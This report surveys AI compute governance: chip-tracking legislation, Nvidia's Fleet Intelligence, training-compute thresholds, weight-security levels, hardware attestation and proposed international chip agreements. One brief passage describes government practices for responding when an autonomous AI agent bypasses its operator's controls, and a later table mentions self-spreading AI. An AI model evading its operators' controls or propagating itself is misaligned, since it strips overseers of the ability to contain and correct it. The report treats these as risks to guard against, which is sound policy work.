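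The committee's version leaves much to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical check, as long as it was feasible at the time. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. If Commerce chose attestations, the law could require little more than a statement from the chip's owner.

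Site audits, which the committee's version describes as "periodic", would also satisfy it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare. The objection is fair after the Super Micro case, though the word "periodic" would not stop Commerce from making surprise visits. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. That would not pay for many inspectors, so companies would probably have to do most of the work.

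The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do the tracking, although they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

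Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's own products support his claim that tracking is feasible. The association has a stronger case on testing, because a prototype that locates chips whose owners cooperate does not show how well the method would work against a smuggler with money and engineers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. An open-source program that the customer installs on its servers sends GPU readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works on Hopper chips, such as the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Only Blackwell and Rubin chips get a cryptographic check that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

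Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that smugglers could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first scheduled hearing in Congress, Nvidia said it would also require the tool of neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to prove the identity and location of their hardware when BIS checks them, and Nvidia will also inspect sites in person after delivery.

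The requirement gives Nvidia leverage because a neocloud that refuses risks losing its supply of new chips. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties or said when the requirement takes effect. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. A shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never registers as a cloud provider would not be covered. Nvidia also runs the system itself, a conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

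### Security flaws and foreign distrust

Critics argue that a tracking law would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that built-in location checks could create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Others compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a backdoor built in for American law enforcement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that its text explicitly forbids such backdoors. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* adds that a check can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its users do.

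These replies are convincing about the design, since a chip that signs a random number reveals nothing about its owner's data, but the software could still contain mistakes. A central list of where the world's AI chips are would also be an attractive target for spies and saboteurs, whichever method produced it.

Foreign buyers may distrust the chips even if the technology is sound. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a tracking mandate would suggest growing US government control over American AI technology and so raise doubts about its security, reliability and privacy. China has already used the issue. Fortune (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that it could track and remotely disable its H20 chips, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied having any backdoor. It will probably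 lose few sales to distrust while buyers have so few alternatives.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends location checks against critics who say they are not worth the trouble because determined smugglers will beat them. It concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. That could make the largest diversions much riskier, even if small ones continued.

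### What a location does not reveal

Tracking a chip is different from controlling it. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to check that chips are where their licences allow and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act deals with the location checks. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a GPU or change how it runs, so if Nvidia found a chip in Shenzhen, it could report the chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a valid licence to operate. Designs such as the one in *5G CATS* would build this enforcement into the hardware.

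A simple signal check also doesn't show what a chip is being used for. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how busy each GPU is and how much power it draws, but it does not identify the customer or the model. A company in Beijing could train a model on a chip in Malaysia, and the chip would still pass every location check. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, so even perfect location tracking would miss more compute than Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips provide.

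For AI safety, the main benefit of tracking chips would be a reliable record of who holds large numbers of them. Regulators could use it to decide which data centres to examine, and Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help governments monitor international agreements on AI. But the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad, so it would add nothing to the record about chips in the United States, which has almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

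## Standards for measuring compute and securing hardware

Regulators can use customer records and location checks to find out who has AI chips. To regulate training runs or demand better security, governments also have to agree on standards for how to count an operation and how well a data centre must protect what is inside it.

A standard is a written description of how to make, measure or do something, precise enough for someone else to check the result. It is not binding by itself. A law binds everyone it covers, and a licence permits one party to do something the law otherwise forbids. A certificate is a tester's statement that a particular product or company meets a standard. For example, a security standard might require a second person's approval before anyone copies a model's weights. A law could impose this requirement on every large developer, an export licence could impose it on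 one data centre in Abu Dhabi, and an auditor could certify that the data centre complies.

Governments play an enabling role when they write standards, because companies still design, make and run the hardware. Standards let a buyer ask for a known level of security instead of negotiating each detail, and they let a chipmaker build one design for many customers.

Governments can give voluntary standards force in several ways. US procurement rules require federal contractors to follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the standards agency NIST, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) by the law firm Wiley Rein. Licence terms can do the same abroad, as when the Commerce Department attached security requirements to its approval of chip sales to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain. Courts and regulators may also use a standard to judge whether a company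 was careful, and are expected to use NIST's draft guidelines on AI and cybersecurity this way, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

### Counting the compute in a training run

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not create such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26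 operations, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same threshold from January 2027. The federal government has had no reporting threshold for training runs since President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

The European Commission (2025) accepts two ways of estimating training compute. One starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

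A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the total is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of California's. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens would exceed the EU threshold.

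The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, but many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when it counts only the 37 billion active parameters. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would wrongly put the model far above the EU threshold.

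The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilisation

DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so this matches the first estimate if the chips averaged about a third of that speed. This fraction, called utilisation, is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to check because it depends on the developer's own software.

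Developers also need to know which operations to include. The Commission wants them to count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data (training text written by another model), including text they later discard. Suppose one trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic. The developer generates five trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model and keeps the best fifth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the discarded text did not count, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24.

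The Commission does not count compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or training a parent model for distillation. The last exclusion means a developer could train a very large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that stays below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this loophole and three others, including the use of extra computing power after training.

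Estimates near the threshold are also imprecise. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whereas the American TPP measure for chips gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. Regulators therefore cannot convert one measure into the other without knowing which number format the developer used. No jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the totals developers report.

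### Protecting data centres and model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the training run without needing the chips, so limits on compute also need good security. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each.

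| Level | Attackers it should stop | Detailed standard in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | – |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal insiders | 262 controls from RAND |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | – |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | First revision of a draft standard |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts its 262 controls from NIST's catalogue, which many companies already use, and estimates that a developer could introduce them within 6 to 12 months. But SL3 is not designed to stop determined states, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) counts among the attackers that frontier data centres face. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) claims only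 that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" attacks by such states.

Research know-how is even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal it, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Such leaks also help outsiders train capable models with less compute, which makes any fixed compute threshold less effective.

NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026) lists threats to the computing equipment and suggests basic remedies. It builds on the *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), which NIST wrote with national laboratories and defence bodies for scientific supercomputers. The draft leaves buildings, power, staff and supply chains to a related project. Private companies do not have to follow the draft,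 though Wiley Rein expects that the final version may appear in government contracts.

One threat in the draft is an attack on the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. An attacker who takes it over can alter the server's firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Malicious firmware can remain after the owner reinstalls the operating system or even replaces the disk.

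Guo and Tomlinson also treat autonomous AI agents as potential insiders, which brings the security work closer to AI safety. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for responding when an agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government.

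### How a chip can prove what it is running

Ordinary security software cannot reliably detect tampered firmware, because the firmware starts first and can deceive it. Engineers therefore build a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that nobody can change after manufacture and that checks everything else:

1. In the factory, the chipmaker permanently stores a private key and a small start-up program in the chip.
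2. When the chip powers up, this program checks that the chipmaker has signed the first piece of firmware.
3. If the signature is valid, that firmware runs and checks the next piece. If not, the chip refuses to load it.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere, such as a customer or regulator, check the result. It uses the same kind of signed challenge as a location check, but this time the content of the reply matters and not its speed:

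1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and security settings.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

Nvidia's H100 already has both features. Cloud customers use them for confidential computing, which hides their data even from the data centre's operator. A regulator could use them to confirm that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not to learn which model it is training or how many other chips are taking part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs. Nvidia now advertises it for racks of 72 Rubin chips, but a frontier training run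 needs hundreds of such racks.

The protection is also weaker against someone with physical access to the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. They then used the keys to undermine Nvidia's checks, which rely partly on those processors. A government that suspects a server's operator can't share a cloud customer's reasonable hope that the operator won't do this.

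### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, assesses 20 mechanisms for governing compute. Ansari collected proposals from policy and engineering papers published from 2022 to 2026, merged those that overlapped and sorted them by purpose: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari then rated each one's readiness on a four-point scale, rating different versions separately where necessary. When sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious one.

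| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software location checks, attestation with commercial chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of training, off-switches |
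| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Chips that start a run only if several parties approve |

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private. They still show that most of what works today depends on access to a building or a company's records, while a treaty between rivals would need tools that nobody has built.

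On-chip metering would count operations inside the chip, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust the owner's figures. The cheapest version would reuse the counters engineers already use to find faults, but an owner could tamper with them through the firmware. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This would be easier to protect, but no one knows how much it would slow the chip down.

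A third design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block allows a limited number of operations, then stops an essential circuit unless the owner has obtained a new signed licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the system would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that blocks this small can also hold the defences they need against physical attack.

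The same blocks could also be used to switch a chip off. A milder proposal would reduce a chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the idea has a commercial precedent. How to make the lock withstand an attack by a determined owner remains unsolved.

A meter alone does not show the size of a training run. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 10^21 operations a month, whether it uses them to train one huge model, train many small ones or answer users' questions. A regulator looking for a run of 10^25 FLOP would have to know which 10,000 chips had worked together that month.

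Proof of training could supply that link. The developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier then repeats randomly chosen segments of the training and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would take 10^24 FLOP, which is still a substantial computation. The two sides would also need a computer that both trust, and researchers have not yet proved that a developer cannot fake the records.

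Ansari thinks these mechanisms can be breakable as long as cheating would cost a company more than complying, and a state couldn't cheat without leaving evidence that inspectors could find. Even a state's laboratories can't secretly alter many thousands of chips one at a time.

### Whether there is enough time

Ansari uses a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, when Ansari's review appeared, the full 5.5 to 8 years would end between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari claims that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs for about that long, until roughly 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones.

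The review gives no source for either date, and the evidence on manufacturing differs between China and the rest of the world. Huawei already sells AI chips, and no foreign government can require it to put meters in them, so the opportunity has passed for those chips unless Beijing agrees. Outside China, TSMC still makes nearly all AI chips and could well continue to do so past 2032.

The four years for deployment may be too long. If the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody retires old chips, chips sold in the last *n* years make up 1 − *g*^−*n* of that total.

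| Years since sales of metered chips began | Share of computing power at 2.5-fold growth | Share at 1.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 41% |
| 4 | 97% | 65% |

At the recent growth rate, metered chips would dominate within two years, but it would take much longer if AI investment slowed. Unmetered chips would also remain dangerous even after they became a small share of the total. One percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 is 200,000 chips, as many as the largest known cluster had in March 2025.

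Ansari is probably right that governments should start the research soon, because the development estimate is already more than two years old and metering still has no working prototype. The comparison with manufacturing is less convincing, because better algorithms and distributed training may make the mechanisms less useful well before TSMC loses its position.

### Who writes the standards

Official bodies such as NIST and the International Organization for Standardization publish many of these standards, but companies supply much of the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers among more than 50 participants in the work on SL5. Wiley Rein advises companies to comment on NIST's draft so that the final version gives them enough flexibility.

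Chip companies' knowledge is necessary, but a dominant company can steer a standard towards what it already sells. If regulators accepted only Nvidia's form of attestation, AMD and Google would have to copy a competitor, and the regulators would depend on Nvidia's records. Open designs reduce this risk. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have developed Caliptra, a root of trust whose design anyone can inspect and use.

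A hardware standard is easier to introduce because a few designers and one foundry could put it into most new chips. But mistakes are expensive to correct because finished chips are spread around the world. If someone breaks a signature method that is fixed in the hardware, no software update can repair it, and owners in dozens of countries would have to replace their chips.

China has its own standards for trusted hardware, including the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does the same job as the Trusted Platform Module in most Western computers but uses Chinese encryption methods. In 2003 China tried to make foreign companies adopt its technology by announcing that wireless devices sold there would have to use a domestic security standard, WAPI. It suspended the plan the next year after American objections. A foreign inspector could check a Huawei chip by remote attestation only if China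 shared the necessary public keys and both sides accepted the same list of approved firmware.

Foreign buyers have reasons to distrust American standards too. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a backdoor in the generator, NIST advised against using it and later removed it from the standard. The NSA also helped write the October 2026 practices on AI agents, which add nothing to chips. Buyers may be more suspicious if the same agencies work on hardware.

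An off-switch increases the risk further, because anyone who stole the licensing key could shut down data centres around the world. Some designers propose requiring a majority of participating governments to approve new licences. That would stop Washington from acting alone, but someone could still have hidden a flaw in the hardware during design or manufacture. Publishing the design helps only if the factory followed it, so a government that distrusts the chipmaker would still have to cut open a sample of chips and compare them with the published design.

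## International agreements on chips spread across many countries

Security standards and hardware checks work abroad only if someone can get the chips' owners to accept them. A few governments have power over the production of AI chips, but the finished chips are in data centres in many countries. A government can influence chips in another country through its power over supply, through its allies, or with the consent of that country's government.

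Extraterritorial control means a state applies its own law to what people do in other countries. One example is the American licence requirement of November 2026 for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, none of which had to agree.

A supplier cartel is a group of producers, such as the oil-exporting countries in OPEC, that agree on how much to sell or to whom. Under mutual verification, each party accepts a limit and lets the others check that it complies.

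| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Why others comply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraterritorial control | No other state | They need the controlling state's technology | Chips made without that technology |
| Supplier cartel | The main producing states | They need new chips | Chips already sold, and producers outside the group |
| Mutual verification | Every state that accepts checks | They want the same limits on their rivals | Hidden chips, and states that refuse to join |

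American export controls, which the Netherlands and Japan partly match, already combine the first two. Neither would let China see what American companies are training, so China has no reason to treat them as a shared safety measure.

### The main proposals

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III of the NPT lets members export nuclear material and processing equipment only to countries that accept safeguards, which are checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members of the chip agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that fell short could regain access by complying.

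The agreement would grow in four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record it in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.
2. They record every change of owner, hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit at random.
3. They require security features in new chips.
4. They withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

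Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. The agreement would then be a supplier cartel that demands inspection as a condition of sale.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes starting with the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips. These countries would create an agency to oversee the training and running of AI models. Chip owners would report their computing to the agency and their own government, and the hardware would later report it directly. The agency could lower the limits on computation as algorithms improved. Countries that joined could get technical help, and the rest would lose access to high-end hardware.

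*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop training above an agreed threshold anywhere in the world. Each chip would be licensed for a limited number of operations and need a new licence once it had used them up, so authorities could pause training by refusing renewals. The plan would also track chips, their owners, and the machines and materials used in chipmaking.

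The plan also includes production quotas. Governments would license the output of advanced chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs, and coordinate the totals as OPEC does. A quota would slow the growth in the total stock of computing power without stopping it. If sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the last year's sales make up about 60% of the stock. If a quota froze sales at that level, the stock would still grow by 60% in the next year, compared with 150% without a quota. A quota would also make chips scarcer for hospitals and drug designers, because manufacturers cannot tell how customers will use them.

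*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. No one could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

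The ceiling is low enough that developers could not repeat even the DeepSeek-R1 run, which Scher and colleagues estimate used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to perform 10^22.

Better algorithms would soon make these limits too loose, as they would any fixed threshold. To give the same protection, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, or in eight months at the 60-fold rate. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI models more capable. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a long halt work.

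| Proposal | Duties of chip producers | Duties of chip holders | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Register chips and sell large quantities only to compliant countries | Accept safeguards and random audits | No large purchases until they comply |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Withhold high-end chips from non-members | Report computation and stay within the agency's limits | No access to high-end chips |
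| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Keep to quotas and build limits into chips | Declare ownership and use, and renew licences | Export licences and caps on purchases |
| Scher and colleagues | Let the coalition track all new chips | Move larger clusters to monitored sites and obey the training ceiling | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption of dangerous projects |

These proposals are less independent than they look. Barnett co-wrote the strictest one, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart's earlier report. All of these writers already favour strong limits on AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that governments would accept the proposals.

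### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield's best evidence for the comparison is his count of suppliers. Each controlled nuclear item has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. A chip agreement would therefore need active support from fewer governments. It could also leave most of the industry alone, because only about one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips.

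But the comparison concerns production, and much of the difficulty comes from chips that already exist. Only five countries had tested nuclear weapons when governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, whereas companies have sold millions of AI chips around the world as ordinary commercial goods.

Chips are also harder to judge by inspection than uranium is. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. An inspector can measure that difference, but an H100 chip looks the same whatever it is computing.

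The amount needed to build something dangerous is also more stable for uranium than for compute. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better software won't greatly reduce that amount. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year, and once someone has trained the model, others can copy it for almost nothing.

Belfield argues that regulators benefit from chips being poorly suited to stockpiling, because a country that loses its supply soon falls behind. This helps keep a country from reaching the frontier, but it helps much less in enforcing a fixed ceiling like 10^24 FLOP, which a country can still exceed with old chips.

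Nearly all governments want AI chips for their companies, hospitals and armed forces, whereas most never wanted a nuclear weapon. Access to chips is therefore a stronger reward for joining an agreement than access to nuclear technology was, but a government that loses access will also have more reason to look for another supplier.

International nuclear controls also developed slowly. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 but agreed on its model inspection rules only in the early 1970s. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would have such rules in about 2040. Even then, states can leave such agreements, as North Korea did before it tested a bomb in 2006.

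### How a state could check a rival

A government checking on a rival needs to know whether the rival has undeclared chips and how the declared ones are being used. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many small sites train a model together and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

| Check | What it can show | Weak point |
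|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Which sites and chips a state admits to having | The state can leave some out |
| Production records | How many chips ought to exist | Old, smuggled and secretly made chips |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Inspectors see only the sites they can enter |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings and unusual electricity use | Small or disguised sites, and the work going on inside |
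| Proofs from the chips | Location, software and possibly the type of work | A state that holds the hardware may be able to tamper with it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Witnesses may be afraid or know only part of the work |

These checks are most useful together. If producers report making five million chips in a year and owners declare 4.95 million, inspectors have to explain the other 50,000. Some will have failed or still be in warehouses. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with "material unaccounted for."

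Production records have to be open to both China and the United States. China would want to see how many chips TSMC made for American companies, and the United States would want the same information about SMIC and Huawei. Export controls give Washington good information about TSMC's customers but very little about Chinese output.

Inspectors would also have to find chips sold before the treaty, as Scher and colleagues insist, because even a small share of them could be enough to exceed a low limit on training compute. By Epoch AI's median estimate, one percent of the compute smuggled into China is 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in four or five days.

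Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for the use of declared chips. The owner logs every job and proves that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors can repeat some of the jobs, but this requires a computer that both sides trust, as proof of training does.

A treaty with a lower ceiling is much harder to verify, even with the same inspectors and equipment, because data centre owners must account for more of their computing. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has about 175 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 of them. To rule out such a run, the owner would have to account for 99.6% of the year's computing. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, about 60% would be enough.

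Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. They could still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but would be inefficient in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check that no one added cables, and training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit.

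Most hardware-based proofs still need years of development. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace them, so a treaty would not have to wait for better chips if states were willing to open their data centres. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to check but would mean losing the benefits of existing AI.

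### Sovereignty, military sites and countries without chips

Governments dislike letting foreign officials into strategic industries. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on what each side could observe for itself with satellites, aircraft and seismographs. In the 1990s, American drug companies also lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. To address these objections, Belfield proposes inspecting only a few randomly chosen racks in the largest clusters.

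An equal ceiling would also require the United States to give up more, because it has far more AI compute than China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, but they think this is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. An American president who thought the risk was far smaller would have little reason to accept. Scher and colleagues themselves say that neither government was worried enough to stop in mid-2025.

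Under the proposal, the United States and China would initially form the agreement's executive council. That leaves out the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies control essential steps in production, although the council could later admit states with such leverage. Including Taiwan would be harder, because China claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. One possible solution is to follow the example of the IAEA, which has inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants for decades although Taiwan is not a member.

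Military data centres are probably the hardest sites to open to inspectors. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust. The inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads, which is easier than finding out what a computer is doing. Governments can also revoke their consent to monitoring. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, in 2023.

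Whether it is safe to exempt military sites depends on how many chips each side could hide there. With 10,000 hidden H100s, a side could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost ten months.

Belfield concedes that critics could call his agreement unfair to countries that neither make chips nor own many. Critics say the same of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it too allows some states to have a dangerous capability and forbids it to others. He expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits if they lack effective rules of their own. But he argues that export controls already divide countries, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to regain access.

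Al Ramiah and colleagues add that countries with few regulators may need outside money or technical help to do their share of the checking. Barnett proposes giving small buyers access to chips through large cloud companies instead of selling them hardware, which would make the chips easier to track. For a country without its own data centres, this may be the cheapest way to use AI, but the foreign company or its government could end the service at any time. Guaranteeing computing time in the treaty would make the offer more credible, but none of these proposals sets out such a guarantee in detail.

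### Which options governments could lose

Barnett identifies 15 developments that would make a future agreement impossible, even if governments wanted one, and judges how easily governments could undo each.

| Can governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new training methods and heavier use of inference; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can spread by itself |
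| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; better distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

The spread of chips is harder to reverse than a political decision but easier to reverse than the spread of knowledge. A state that refuses inspections this year may accept them after a frightening accident, but nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. Barnett thinks governments could recover chips from hidden sites with enough political support, but that a very wide spread of chips might be effectively permanent.

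Planning for a treaty could make the problem worse, because a government that expects a ban may stockpile chips beforehand and keep them out of any register. This is a reason to start counting chips before negotiations on limits begin.

Barnett admits that no one knows where the points of no return are and therefore recommends acting early. This is sensible for cheap measures, such as a registry, that would be useful even without a treaty, but the argument is weaker for expensive ones because the same uncertainty would justify acting at almost any time. His ratings are also his own judgement, and he starts from the view that governments may need to halt frontier AI.

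### The US–China talks

Public pressure for limits has grown faster than official support for them. Scher and colleagues recount that in late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. In the weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, prominent people in technology and politics increasingly called for stricter regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

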